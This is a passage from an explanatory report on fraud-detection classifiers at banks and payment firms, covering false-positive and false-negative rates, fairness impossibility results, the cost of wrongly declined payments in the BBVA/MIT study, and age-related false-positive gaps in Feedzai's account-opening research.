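# Unequal error rates in bank and payment fraud detection, and the cost of false positives

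## How fraud classifiers work and how their errors are counted

Banks, card issuers and payment companies search applications, payments and accounts for the few that involve fraud. They do much of this work with a fraud classifier, a statistical model that scores how likely each case is to be fraudulent. When the score passes a set threshold, the institution acts, for example by blocking or delaying the payment, freezing the account or sending the case to a human reviewer.

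The institution can flag an honest customer by mistake (a false positive) or let a fraud through (a false negative). Either error can be more common in one group of customers than in another. A group with more false positives has more trouble opening accounts and paying for things, while a group with more false negatives is less protected from thieves.

Evidence of unequal error rates varies widely in strength. A researcher with access to a bank's records can measure differences in error rates between groups. An outsider often sees only how often the bank flags each group. The bank may flag one group more because its model makes more mistakes about that group, because the group's cases contain more fraud, or both. A customer's complaint about an account that stopped working may be fair, but nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

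### From a card payment to a label

The Fraud Detection Handbook's chapter *Credit card fraud detection system* describes a typical system of five layers. The first checks basics such as whether the card is active and whether the balance and spending limit cover the purchase. The second applies blocking rules, which investigators write by hand and which use only the information in the payment request. One such rule might refuse any internet payment on an unsecured website. Both layers finish within milliseconds, and a payment that passes them goes through.

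The system then works out the cardholder's average spending, the number of payments that day and the place of the last purchase. It combines these with the payment's own details to form the model's inputs, or features. A second set of handwritten rules uses the features to score the payment. For example, a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent might get 0.95. The classifier also scores the payment, using the odds of fraud it has estimated from past payments labelled fraudulent or genuine.

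In this design, the classifier scores a payment that has already gone through, so a high score mainly protects the card against further theft. Other systems score payments earlier. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at eBay that can block a payment either before or after the card issuer authorises it.

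Many institutions use two thresholds instead of the single one described in textbooks. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a system in which the bank approves cases below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one and sends the rest to an analyst. The thresholds depend on the cost of each kind of mistake. In the handbook's account, the investigator phones the cardholder to find out whether the payment was genuine, then enters the answer into the system as a label. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and they may start ignoring alerts when too many prove false.

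It is hard to find out how often reviewers are right. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, describes reviews as expensive and open to human error. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, relies on assumed accuracy rates. Its simulated analyst refuses 85% of flagged fraudulent payments when a thief has taken over the account, but only 55% when a thief has talked the victim into paying. The analyst also wrongly refuses 3% of flagged legitimate payments.

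### From an application to a label

Applications for new accounts go through fewer steps. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) generated a public dataset from one large consumer bank's online applications and describe the bank's process in *Turning the Tables*. The bank first screens out people it isn't allowed to serve or chooses not to, such as applicants under 18. It then assembles features, including details the applicant supplies, like employment status, and others the bank derives, like whether the phone number is valid or how many applications have come from the same postcode. If the classifier's score is above the threshold, the bank rejects the application. Otherwise the applicant gets an account and a credit card.

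Whether a case is labeled as fraud depends on what happens later. A fraudster who has stolen or invented an identity quickly spends up to the card's limit, or uses the account to receive illicit payments, and the bank bears the loss.

A bank can also have analysts review flagged cases before it rejects them. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, studied how to divide fraud alerts between a classifier and nine analysts, each with a limited workload. Their analysts were synthetic too, because large datasets of real analysts' decisions are scarce.

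### Account-opening fraud, card fraud and scams

The information available to a classifier depends on the type of fraud. In account-opening fraud, the bank has no history with the applicant, and an honest person it wrongly stops is not yet a customer. In card fraud, the thief makes the payment, but the bank knows how the real cardholder usually spends. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, attributes around 65% of fraudulent remote card payments in 2024 to stolen card details.

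In a scam, the victim sends the money, probably from their usual phone, so the device signals that indicate an account takeover are absent. Manipulation of the payer accounted for 71% of fraudulent credit transfers by number in 2024, up from 55% a year earlier.

These frauds also differ in their base rate, the share of cases that are fraudulent. At the bank that Jesus and colleagues describe, 0.85% to 1.5% of applications were fraudulent, depending on the month. Card fraud is far rarer. The EBA and ECB counted 17.06 million frauds in 111.05 billion payments with European cards in 2024, or 0.015%. The rate for credit transfers was 0.002%. Among card payments, 0.068% of those made remotely were fraudulent, against 0.003% of those made in person. A group that shops online more will tend to have a higher base rate for that reason alone.

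For card fraud and scams, a group's base rate mostly reflects how often thieves target its members or succeed against them, rather than how honest the members are. Even in account opening, the fraudster may only be pretending to belong to the group. Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* that fraudsters tend to pose as older people, who have larger credit lines to exhaust.

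### One table of counts

Suppose a hypothetical classifier screens a million card payments, with fraud occurring at the European base rate, and flags 60% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Legitimate | 9,998 | 989,852 | 999,850 |
| Total | 10,088 | 989,912 | 1,000,000 |

The 9,998 flagged legitimate payments are the false positives, and the 60 unflagged frauds are the false negatives. Each of the usual measures is one cell of the table divided by another.

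| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of legitimate cases that the model flags | 9,998 / 999,850 | 1.0% |
| Recall, or true positive rate | Share of frauds that the model flags | 90 / 150 | 60% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of frauds that the model misses; 1 minus recall | 60 / 150 | 40% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | 90 / 10,088 | 0.9% |
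| False positive ratio | False positives for each fraud caught | 9,998 / 90 | 111 |
| Flag rate | Share of all cases that the model flags | 10,088 / 1,000,000 | 1.0% |

The classifier flags 1% of honest payments (the FPR), yet more than 99% of its flags are wrong because honest payments far outnumber frauds. One per cent of almost a million honest payments is about 10,000 false flags, and there are only 150 frauds. Even a classifier that caught all 150 at the same FPR would be wrong in 98.5% of its flags.

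Account opening is less extreme. In Pombal and colleagues' study, about 1% of the bank's applications were fraudulent, and the business capped the FPR at 5%. Of 10,000 applications, 9,900 would be honest, and a 5% FPR would wrongly flag 495 of them. Even if the model caught all 100 frauds, about five in six flags would be mistakes.

An auditor compares groups by calculating the same measures for each one. In *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024) sort these measures by what the customer stands to lose. They treat differences in recall as a matter of protection against fraud, and differences in FPR or precision as a matter of service quality, since each false positive may mean a declined payment.

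When both groups' error rates are small, the difference between them can look small even if one rate is much larger than the other. FPRs of 0.2% and 0.1% differ by only 0.1 percentage points, but honest customers in the first group are twice as likely to be flagged. Kamalaruban and colleagues therefore also divide the difference by the larger rate. The FPR ratio, which is the lowest group FPR divided by the highest, gives the same information. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and in this example it is 0.5.

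There is also reason to count the people wrongly flagged as well as the payments. With a false positive rate of 1% per payment, a customer who makes 100 legitimate payments a year has a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because the same unusual habits are likely to trigger flags repeatedly, which would concentrate the flags on fewer people.

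Published precision figures can also be misleadingly high, because researchers often keep every fraud in a test set but discard most of the legitimate cases. This raises precision but doesn't change recall. Discarding a random 99% of the legitimate payments in the table above, for example, would raise precision from 0.9% to about 47% without any change to the model. The test set in *SR-Fraud* (2026), a paper on payment fraud, has 813 frauds among 16,140 payments, or 5.04%, which the paper says is not the real prevalence.

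### Why the false positive rate follows the base rate

Precision, recall, FPR and the base rate are not free to vary independently. Let a group contain N cases, and let p be its base rate. There are p × N frauds, and the model catches recall × p × N of them. For each fraud it catches, it raises (1 − precision)/precision wrong flags. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p) × N legitimate cases gives the FPR. N cancels out:

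**FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × recall**

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this identity to study tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but the derivation doesn't depend on the court setting. This example applies the identity to two groups of 10,000 bank customers, with one case per customer, and a classifier with 60% recall and 20% precision in both groups.

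| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Frauds | 200 | 50 |
| Frauds caught | 120 | 30 |
| Flags | 600 | 150 |
| False positives | 480 | 120 |
| Legitimate cases | 9,800 | 9,950 |
| FPR | 4.9% | 1.2% |

The bank catches the same share of fraud in both groups, and a flag is equally likely to be correct in both, but an honest customer in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. When fraud is rare, p/(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so if the groups have equal precision and recall, the ratio of their FPRs is very close to the ratio of their base rates.

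The bank cannot equalize precision, recall and FPR across these two groups at once, and Chouldechova goes through the options. The bank can accept unequal FPRs, as in the table. It can keep precision at 20% in both groups and lower group A's FPR to 1.2%, but then recall in group A falls to about 15%, and the bank catches 30 of the 200 frauds instead of 120. Or it can keep recall at 60% and the FPR at 1.2% in both groups and let precision differ, in which case precision in group A would be about 50%.

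Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may be the best choice in at least some cases, and suggests setting a separate threshold for each group as one way to get it. But raising the threshold for group A lowers both that group's FPR and its recall. To cut the FPR to 1.2% and still catch 120 frauds, the bank needs a model that is better at telling honest customers in group A from thieves.

### What the impossibility results prove

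Chouldechova's theorem follows directly from the identity. If base rates differ between two groups, a classifier with equal precision in both cannot also have equal FPRs and equal FNRs. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes an exception for a classifier that makes no false positives. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that equal recall and equal precision can coexist with unequal base rates if FPRs are allowed to differ.

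In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result about scores before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three requirements for a score. It should be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the customers in a group who score 0.3 are fraudulent. Honest people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should fraudsters.

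Their proof starts from calibration, which means that the scores in a group add up to the number of frauds in it. If x is the average score of honest cases and y is the average score of fraudulent ones, then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). If two groups have the same y but different p, x must also differ, unless y is 1 and the scores are perfect. With the base rates above and an average score of 0.3 for frauds, honest customers' scores average 0.014 in group A and 0.0035 in group B.

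All three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that nearly meeting all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, including scoring by a panel of human experts.

Neither theorem proves that every calibrated fraud score has unequal FPRs. Chouldechova's theorem assumes that precision is equal across groups at the threshold in use, which calibration does not guarantee. If one group's flagged cases score just above the threshold and the other's score far above it, precision will differ even though the score is calibrated for both groups. A bank that wants to explain a gap in FPRs by a difference in base rates has to measure precision at the threshold it uses.

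The identity holds for a carelessly built or biased model as well as for a good one, so it doesn't show that a gap is justified. It can show how much of a gap the base rates account for. Pombal and colleagues work this out by dividing one group's identity by the other's. If honest customers in one group are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged, and fraud is only twice as common in that group, roughly a factor of two must come from differences in precision or recall. I don't think either theorem shows that such a gap is inevitable.

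### Missing outcomes for blocked cases

A bank computes the base rate of fraud from its labels, which are imperfect. For card payments, the labels come mostly from chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and asks for the money back. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) notes that some cardholders never notice a fraud and that some chargebacks have nothing to do with fraud. Labels also come late. Qu and colleagues tested their system on payments from April to July 2026 and let the chargebacks accumulate until 1 September.

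Blocking a payment leaves a bigger gap in the labels, because a payment that never happens cannot produce a chargeback. The training data of Qu and colleagues contained about 2.06 million labeled approved payments and 3.91 million unlabeled blocked ones. Similarly, Jesus and colleagues point out that a bank learns the truth only about the applicants it accepts. In card fraud, calling the cardholder can recover some of the missing labels, but investigators have time to check only a few alerts.

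In a trial reported in *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021), an app used a tool called Daredevil to challenge 12,474 suspicious payments. The tool passed 7,612 and blocked 4,862. Twelve of the passed payments led to chargebacks, and the paper reports a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.16%. That figure is the share of passed payments that proved fraudulent, whereas the FNR is the share of frauds that got through. Calculating the FNR requires the number of frauds among the blocked payments, which can't be determined from the chargebacks. If half of the blocked payments were frauds, the FNR was about 0.5%. If only twelve were, the FNR was 50%, and the tool had blocked 39% of the legitimate payments it challenged.

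A bank that still needs a base rate must decide how to treat its blocked cases, and both obvious choices give misleading results. Suppose it blocks every flagged case in the two-group example. If it records them all as fraud, the base rate rises from 2% to 6.8% in group A and from 0.5% to 1.7% in group B, and the measured FPR is zero in both groups because every block counts as correct. If it leaves the blocked cases out, the base rates fall to about 0.85% and 0.2%.

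Wrongful blocks can also lead to more wrongful blocks. Suppose two groups have the same true fraud rate, but an old rule wrongly blocks more people in one of them. If the bank records those blocks as fraud, that group appears to have a higher fraud rate, the next model learns to flag it more often, and the false base rate seems to justify the result. Pombal and colleagues deliberately corrupted some labels and found that wrong labels can harm or help a group, depending on the direction of the error. Chouldechova raised the same concern about crime data. Many offenders are never caught, so comparing error rates may be misleading if the chance of getting caught differs between groups.

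One remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes. Qu and colleagues do this with the scores of newer models, which can improve a classifier, but the estimates are still predictions, not observed outcomes. Deng instead proposes random audits, in which the bank picks cases with a known probability, whatever their score, and finds out whether they were fraud. Deng tested this only with simulated audits on public datasets, and even real audits would describe only past cases. Deng proves that, without some assumption linking older audited cases to current ones, a bank's records are consistent with every current automatic decision being right and also with every one being wrong. Audits also take up analysts' time, which automation was meant to save.

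## The BBVA study of wrongly declined card payments and their cost

In 2015 the Spanish bank BBVA began working with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to reduce the number of legitimate card payments that its fraud system flagged. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) reported 54% fewer false positives while catching the same share of fraud. They estimated that this would have saved the bank €190,000 on 1.85 million payments, and BBVA (2018) later published the same figures for the reduction and the saving. The estimated saving depends heavily on the price the researchers put on each wrong decline, which works out at about €1.10.

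### The data and the model

BBVA supplied records of about 904 million payments made with 7.1 million cards over roughly three years. Its fraud reports listed 122,913 cases of someone misusing a card number, or about 0.014% of payments. The Bank of Spain's national figure, which BBVA quotes, was similar, at 17 frauds per 100,000 card payments (0.017%). The paper gives BBVA's rate as "less than 0.002%", which doesn't fit its own table. The fraud reports had no transaction numbers, so the researchers matched them to payments by card, date and amount, and linked 111,897.

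The researchers used all 4.84 million payments on the 34,378 cards with at least one linked fraud, so that the model would have enough fraud to learn from. They trained the model on 2.66 million of these payments, chose the threshold on another 326,000 and tested on the remaining 1.85 million.

Each payment came with details such as its amount, the type of merchant and whether the cardholder was present. The researchers turned these into 93 features, then used a program called Deep Feature Synthesis to add features from the card's history. The program applies simple operations, such as averaging or counting, to a card's past payments, and can apply one operation to the result of another. For instance, it can extract the hour of each past payment and average the hours, so that a purchase at an odd time for that card stands out. Other features record the card's average payment, the usual gap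 between payments and the number of countries it has been used in. The final set had 236 features. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

The researchers compared this model with BBVA's existing system. They had only that system's risk scores and knew little about how it worked, except that it used information about the payment itself and no history. They also trained a second random forest on the 93 payment features alone. At the same target recall, it produced 162,302 false positives, compared with 53,592 for the model with history. Both models were random forests, so most of this reduction must come from the history.

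### How the researchers estimated the saving

For each model, the researchers looked for a threshold that would catch at least 89% of fraud. For the new model they tried two versions, a plain threshold on the model's score and an amount-weighted threshold on the score multiplied by the payment amount. The false positive rates (FPRs) below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Existing system | New model, plain threshold | New model, amount-weighted threshold |
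|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 289,124 | 53,592 | 133,254 |
| FPR | 16.0% | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Precision | 12% | 41% | 22% |
| Missed frauds | 4,741 | 5,247 | 4,729 |
| Cost of false positives | €319,422 | €39,342 | €183,503 |
| Cost of missed frauds | €125,138 | €638,941 | €71,564 |
| Total cost | €444,560 | €678,283 | €255,066 |

With the plain threshold, false positives fell by 81%, but the total cost rose by about half. The new model missed slightly more frauds than the old system, and the frauds it missed were much larger, averaging €122 instead of €26. Weighting by amount fixed this but produced many more false positives than the plain threshold did. The published figures of 54% and €190,000 both come from the amount-weighted version.

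The researchers counted the full payment as the cost of a missed fraud, assuming that BBVA refunds the customer. For wrong declines, they assumed that half of the blocked sales would go through on a second try and that BBVA would lose its interchange fee on the rest. The merchant's bank pays this fee to the bank that issued the card, and the researchers put it at 1.75% of the payment. The existing system's false positives averaged about €126, so each one cost about €1.10. The researchers did not include staff time or lost customers in this cost.

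If each wrong decline had cost BBVA more than about €7, the plain threshold would have been the cheaper choice instead of the amount-weighted one. At €20 each, the total cost would have been about €1.7 million with the plain threshold and €2.7 million with the amount-weighted one.

The results also may not hold for the whole bank. Every card in the test had suffered fraud, and 2.3% of the payments were fraudulent, about 170 times the rate in the full data. If the 7.4% false positive rate held across all 904 million payments, the bank would wrongly flag about 67 million of them while looking for some 123,000 frauds. No bank could handle that many false alarms, so BBVA would need a higher threshold and would catch less fraud. The researchers expected the saving over a full year to be much larger than €190,000, but that figure can't simply be scaled up to all cards, because most of the others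 had no fraud to prevent.

The test used stored data, so MIT News wrote in *Reducing false positives in credit card fraud detection* that the model "could have saved" the money. It also reported that Kanter's company, Feature Labs, was commercialising the technology. Wedge and colleagues left a live trial and a study of customer retention for later. BBVA said its staff had consistently reproduced the reduction with additional data, but gave no new figures.

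The paper doesn't break down false positives by type of customer, so the 54% reduction may have been very uneven across customers. Those with new or rarely used cards probably gained less, because the model had little history to learn their habits from.

### Deriving the threshold from the two costs

A bank can calculate its threshold directly if it knows what each mistake costs. Let q be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of declining an honest payment and C_FN the cost of approving a fraudulent one. Declining the payment is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q) × C_FP. Approving it has an expected cost of q × C_FN. Declining is cheaper when q × C_FN is greater than (1 − q) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

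**q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule. If a wrong decline costs €20 and a missed fraud costs €200, the threshold is a fraud probability of 20/220, or 9.1%. At that probability, both choices have an expected cost of €18.18. At 15%, approving costs €30 on average and declining costs €17, so the bank declines the payment even though 85% of such payments are legitimate.

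Using the BBVA study's €1.10 instead of €20 lowers the threshold to about 0.55%. The bank would then decline a payment that was 99% likely to be legitimate.

This version of the rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, point out that a bank also has to contact the cardholder when a flag is correct. If each flag costs a fixed amount c and a missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, A, the threshold becomes c/A. With a flag cost of €20 and a payment of €200, the threshold is 10%, close to the first answer. In their example, c is €10 and the payment is €1,000, so the bank should block the payment if the probability of fraud is above 1%.

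The amount-weighted threshold in the BBVA study has the same form, because q × A exceeds a fixed number exactly when q exceeds that number divided by A. The bank therefore flags larger payments at lower values of q. The average wrongly flagged payment was about €84 with the plain threshold and €157 with the weighted one, so more of the burden fell on honest people making large purchases.

The rule also works only if q is a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Wedge and colleagues gave the few frauds in their training data as much total weight as all the honest payments, so the model was trained as if half of payments were fraudulent. Elkan shows how to correct scores for this kind of reweighting. In principle, a score of 50% from such a model means that the payment has only an average risk of fraud, which was 2.3% in the test data. A bank that treated the 50% as a probability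 would decline the payment, even though 2.3% is well below the 9.1% threshold.

This kind of error can affect one group more than another. Suppose a model gives payments from recent immigrants a 12% chance of being fraudulent, when 6% of them actually are. With a 9.1% threshold, the bank would decline them all, even though approving them would cost it less.

Researchers have mostly assumed the costs of errors rather than measured them. Elkan assigns a $20 cost to refusing a legitimate card payment because doing so annoys the customer, but the figure is illustrative. *SecureBank* (2025), a paper on bank security, sets the cost of a missed fraud at 50 times that of a false positive, which implies a fraud-probability threshold of about 2%. It describes the ratio as an experimental assumption, not a universal estimate for banks.

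### What a wrong decline costs the bank

Lost fees are the easiest cost to calculate, and they are small. BPC's *Banks losing $160,000 a year* (2026), a press release from a company that sells payment and fraud software, models a hypothetical bank that wrongly declines 50,000 debit payments a month, averaging $30 each. The bank loses $160,000 a year in interchange, or about 27 cents per wrong decline. BPC's estimates for Europe are lower because the law there caps interchange, so the 1.75% rate in the BBVA study may be too high for a European bank. The merchant bears the cost of the lost sale. Wedge and colleagues cite a finding that 32% of shoppers stopped buying from a merchant after a decline and another 26% bought less.

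The bank also has to investigate and contact the customer, which can be very cheap. In a complaint about the British lender Nationwide, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 4604815* records two text messages at 17:12 and the customer confirming the payment to an automated phone line at 17:20. Having a person review the case costs more, and the wage may be a smaller part of that cost than missed fraud. Investigators have time for only a few alerts, so each false alarm takes the place of another that might have been a real fraud. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (2026) describes a JPMorganChase model that found more fraudulent wire transfers without raising the number of alerts.

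The largest cost may be that customers use the card less or leave the bank, but the evidence on this is weak. The best-known field data come from Fiserv, which sells card services to banks. *False Dichotomy* (Davie, 2020) describes Fiserv's study of 20 million US debit cardholders. About 20% stopped using a card after more than one false decline within six months, and average monthly spending per card fell by 15% over the six months after the last false decline. Davie, a Fiserv vice president, also suggests that around 20% may stop after a single false decline, but the study's figures don't show this.

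It is also unclear how much of the drop the declines caused. *Consumers have little patience for false card declines*, an earlier American Banker report on Fiserv's data, gives average monthly spending of about $850 on cards with no false declines, $1,450 on cards with one and $2,100 on cards with two or more. People who use a card heavily give the bank more chances to make a mistake. They may also trigger flags during an expensive month, such as when travelling or moving house, and would spend less afterwards anyway. Some cards fall out of use without any decline. A fairer test would compare customers whose payments scored just above the threshold with customers just below it, since the two groups should be similar in other ways.

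Still, the Fiserv figures allow a rough estimate. A 15% drop from $2,100 is $315 a month. At the BBVA study's fee of 1.75%, the bank would lose about $33 over six months, or at most $17 for each of the two or more declines. That is close to the €20 in the worked example and far above €1.10. The estimate assumes that the declines caused the entire drop, but it also leaves out anything the bank lost after the six months.

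Other companies report the same pattern in less detail. Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024), which promotes the company's risk technology, reports that customers with more than three declines on a card are 2.5 times less likely to use it again. *Smarter Customer Management*, from FICO, which sells fraud scores to banks, describes customers who rarely close the account but move their spending to another card. A bank that counts only closed accounts would therefore miss most of this loss.

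Missed fraud drives customers away too. According to Mendoza College of Business, research by Vamsi Kanuri found that customers lose trust and leave when a bank can't tell them who was responsible for a fraud. Lost customers therefore belong in both C_FN and C_FP. Including them in only one would set the threshold too far toward avoiding that type of error. C_FN also depends on whether the law requires the bank to refund the victim.

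### Industry estimates of false declines

Nobody can count false declines directly, because blocked payments produce no chargebacks. Most of the large estimates come from companies that sell fraud tools or research to the payments industry.

The BBVA researchers relied on Marchini and Van Dyke's *Overcoming False Positives* (2015), a report by the research firm Javelin. According to PYMNTS's *The Truth About False Positives' 3X Factor*, Riskified, which screens merchants' orders for fraud, commissioned a white paper of the same name from Javelin. The main global estimate for 2025 comes from *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026), which van Wezel and Shipper wrote for the research and advisory firm Datos Insights. They interviewed card issuers and processors on three continents and checked the findings at two roundtables. PYMNTS's *47% of Merchants Say False Declines Cost Them Sales* gives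 a figure for merchants. Financial IT's *False Declines Are Quietly Costing Merchants More Than Fraud Itself, Warns Chargebacks911* (2025) repeats the most extreme claim, which comes from a company that sells chargeback prevention.

| Source | Producer's business | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Marchini and Van Dyke | Research, in this case for a seller of fraud screening | $118 billion of US payments declined in a year |
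| van Wezel and Shipper | Research and advice for the industry | $213 billion cost worldwide in 2025, rising to $297 billion by 2029 |
| PYMNTS | Payments news and research | $50 billion in lost revenue |
| BPC | Payment and fraud software | $160,000 a year in lost interchange for one modelled bank |
| Financial IT, quoting Chargebacks911 | Chargeback prevention | Filters can block 75 times more good revenue than fraud |

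The $118 billion is the total value of the declined payments, but MIT News described it as revenue that the errors could cost "a bank". By the BBVA study's formula, declines of that size would cost all card issuers combined about $1 billion. Merchants still receive much of the spending, since many customers pay with another card.

The estimates have also changed a lot over time. Marchini and Van Dyke found that 15% of cardholders had at least one payment declined for suspected fraud in a year. Marchini (2018), in *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*, estimated that 6.7% of consumers were affected in 2017. Davie quotes a projection by another research firm, Aite Group, that losses would reach $443 billion by 2021, more than double van Wezel and Shipper's figure for 2025.

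Some figures mix fraud checks with other causes. *Declined card transactions*, a paper on online payments in Europe, separates declines based on risk from technical failures and ordinary business reasons. Van Wezel and Shipper report that a third of financial institutions have lost 2% to 5% of their customers, but BPC's account of the same research attributes this to payment failures in general, so the figure can't be read as the effect of false positives.

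Van Wezel and Shipper's estimate of $213 billion is the most useful recent figure for the size of the problem, mainly because they explain whom they asked, but it is too uncertain to use for setting a threshold. To set one, a bank would do better to follow its own customers after a wrong decline, as BBVA's research partners proposed to do.

### Costs that fall on the customer

Even a perfect estimate of C_FP would cover only the bank's losses. Harm to a customer counts only if the customer's reaction costs the bank money, for example through a complaint or a closed account.

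The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5346701* concerns Mr D, whose card the British lender MBNA blocked while he was buying a phone. He said he had authorised the payment several times, unblocking the card took over an hour, and he ended up buying a more expensive phone. An investigator for the service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, accepted that the block was inconvenient but found that MBNA had made no error because it had followed its fraud procedures. Mr D lost time and money, but MBNA may have lost nothing, and would have earned a slightly higher fee if he used the same card to buy the more expensive phone.

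The harm also depends on what else the customer can pay with. A customer with a second card may lose a minute at the till, while one with a single card and no savings may have to leave the shopping behind or miss a bill. A frozen account can do far more damage than a single declined payment. Yet the bank is more likely to lose the customer with a second card, because that customer can switch to it.

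Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of wrong declines affect customers who have a second card or savings and 20% affect those who have neither. A wrong decline costs the customer and the bank an average of €20 each, and a missed fraud costs €200.

| | Cost to the customer | Threshold based on it | Cost to the bank | Threshold based on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second card or savings | €5 | 2.4% | €24 | 10.7% |
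| Neither | €80 | 28.6% | €4 | 2.0% |
| Average | €20 | 9.1% | €20 | 9.1% |

A bank that weighed the harm to customers would be much more reluctant to decline a payment from someone with no alternative, while a bank that weighed only its own costs would be more willing to decline it. Using the average hides this conflict because it treats customers with and without an alternative alike. It also hides the effect of repeated mistakes. The Fiserv and Visa figures both concern people with several declines, and a bank that assigns the same cost to each decline has no extra reason to avoid declining the same customer's payments again.

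Some in the industry already recommend treating valuable customers differently. Van Wezel and Shipper advise banks to apply special rules to premium customers. FICO's *To Boost Customer Centricity, Focus on Your High Spenders* found that the highest-spending 20% of accounts made up 70% of spending and roughly 75% of the value of wrongly declined payments. FICO tested a rule that approves high spenders' payments when the fraud score is low, even if another of the bank's rules would decline them. It estimated that the rule would add about $1.8 million in annual revenue for a representative group of cards. Such a rule lowers the false positive rate for high spenders but not for other customers with equally low scores.

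## Age and false positives in online account opening at a European bank

Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software to banks, has published several studies based on online account applications to one large European bank. When its researchers trained models without regard to fairness, the models flagged honest applicants aged 50 and older two to three times as often as younger ones. The researchers measured this gap on real applications, but most of their experiments on its causes used invented groups.

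### The bank's applications

The data cover more than 500,000 applications over eight months. The monthly fraud rate ranged from 0.85% to 1.5% and was higher in the later months. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) describes 67 features for each application, most of them summaries such as the number of applications in the past hour. The bank labelled each account after a few months of activity, when it could tell whether the holder was a fraudster.

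These labels have fewer gaps than those from a system that blocks every suspicious case. According to Jesus and colleagues, the initial screening was minimal, so the bank learned the outcome for almost everyone it could have accepted. The researchers trained their models on the first six months of data and tested them on the last one or two months, because fraudsters change their methods and a bank always uses a model on applications that come after its training data.

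According to *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* (2023), the bank caps the false positive rate (FPR) at 5% because losing wrongly flagged customers could cost more than catching fraud saves. The researchers therefore set each model's threshold for an overall FPR of 5% and compared models by their recall.

In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) compared false positive rates across age groups because a false positive denies an honest person an account and the credit card that comes with it. They point out that the European Union treats holding a bank account as a basic right. The bank bears the loss from a missed fraud, so unequal recall matters less to applicants, although it may matter to people whose identities the fraudsters stole.

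Jesus and colleagues focused on age, though they could also have used income or employment status. They divided applicants at 50, partly because this put about a fifth of applicants in the older group, with a fraud rate about twice that of the younger group (2% against 1%). A different cut-off would produce a different gap. The ages are also self-reported, and fraudsters often pose as older people.

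### False positive rates by age

Feedzai trains hundreds of candidate models before a bank starts using one, and chooses among them by a measure such as recall at a fixed FPR. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues imitated this process, training more than 10,000 models in all, and then compared the FPRs by age. They searched for the settings with the best recall using three standard methods. Random search tries settings at random, Hyperband gives many candidates a little training data and drops the weakest, and TPE concentrates on settings similar to those that have already worked.

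The table shows their test results, averaged over 15 runs, alongside a similar result from *FairGBM*, where the researchers gave recall 95% of the weight in choosing a model. The last two columns are estimates that assume the overall FPR is exactly 5% and the older group makes up a fifth of honest applicants.

| Study and method | Recall | FPR ratio | Estimated FPR, younger | Estimated FPR, older |
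|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and colleagues (2021), random search | 68.1% | 0.45 | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Same study, Hyperband | 68.4% | 0.35 | 3.7% | 10.4% |
| Same study, TPE | 68.5% | 0.34 | 3.6% | 10.6% |
| Cruz and colleagues (2022), random search | 67.3% | 0.36 | 3.7% | 10.2% |

With a ratio of 0.35, older people make up a fifth of honest applicants but about two-fifths of those the model wrongly rejects.

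The 2021 random search found models with almost the same recall as TPE but a noticeably smaller age gap. Part of the gap therefore depends on which of several models with similar recall the bank picks. An earlier version of the study, *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020), found ratios of 0.40 and 0.44 at similar recall.

### The public Bank Account Fraud datasets

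The bank's records are private, so Jesus and colleagues published a synthetic substitute called the Bank Account Fraud (BAF) suite. It contains six datasets, each with a million artificial applications.

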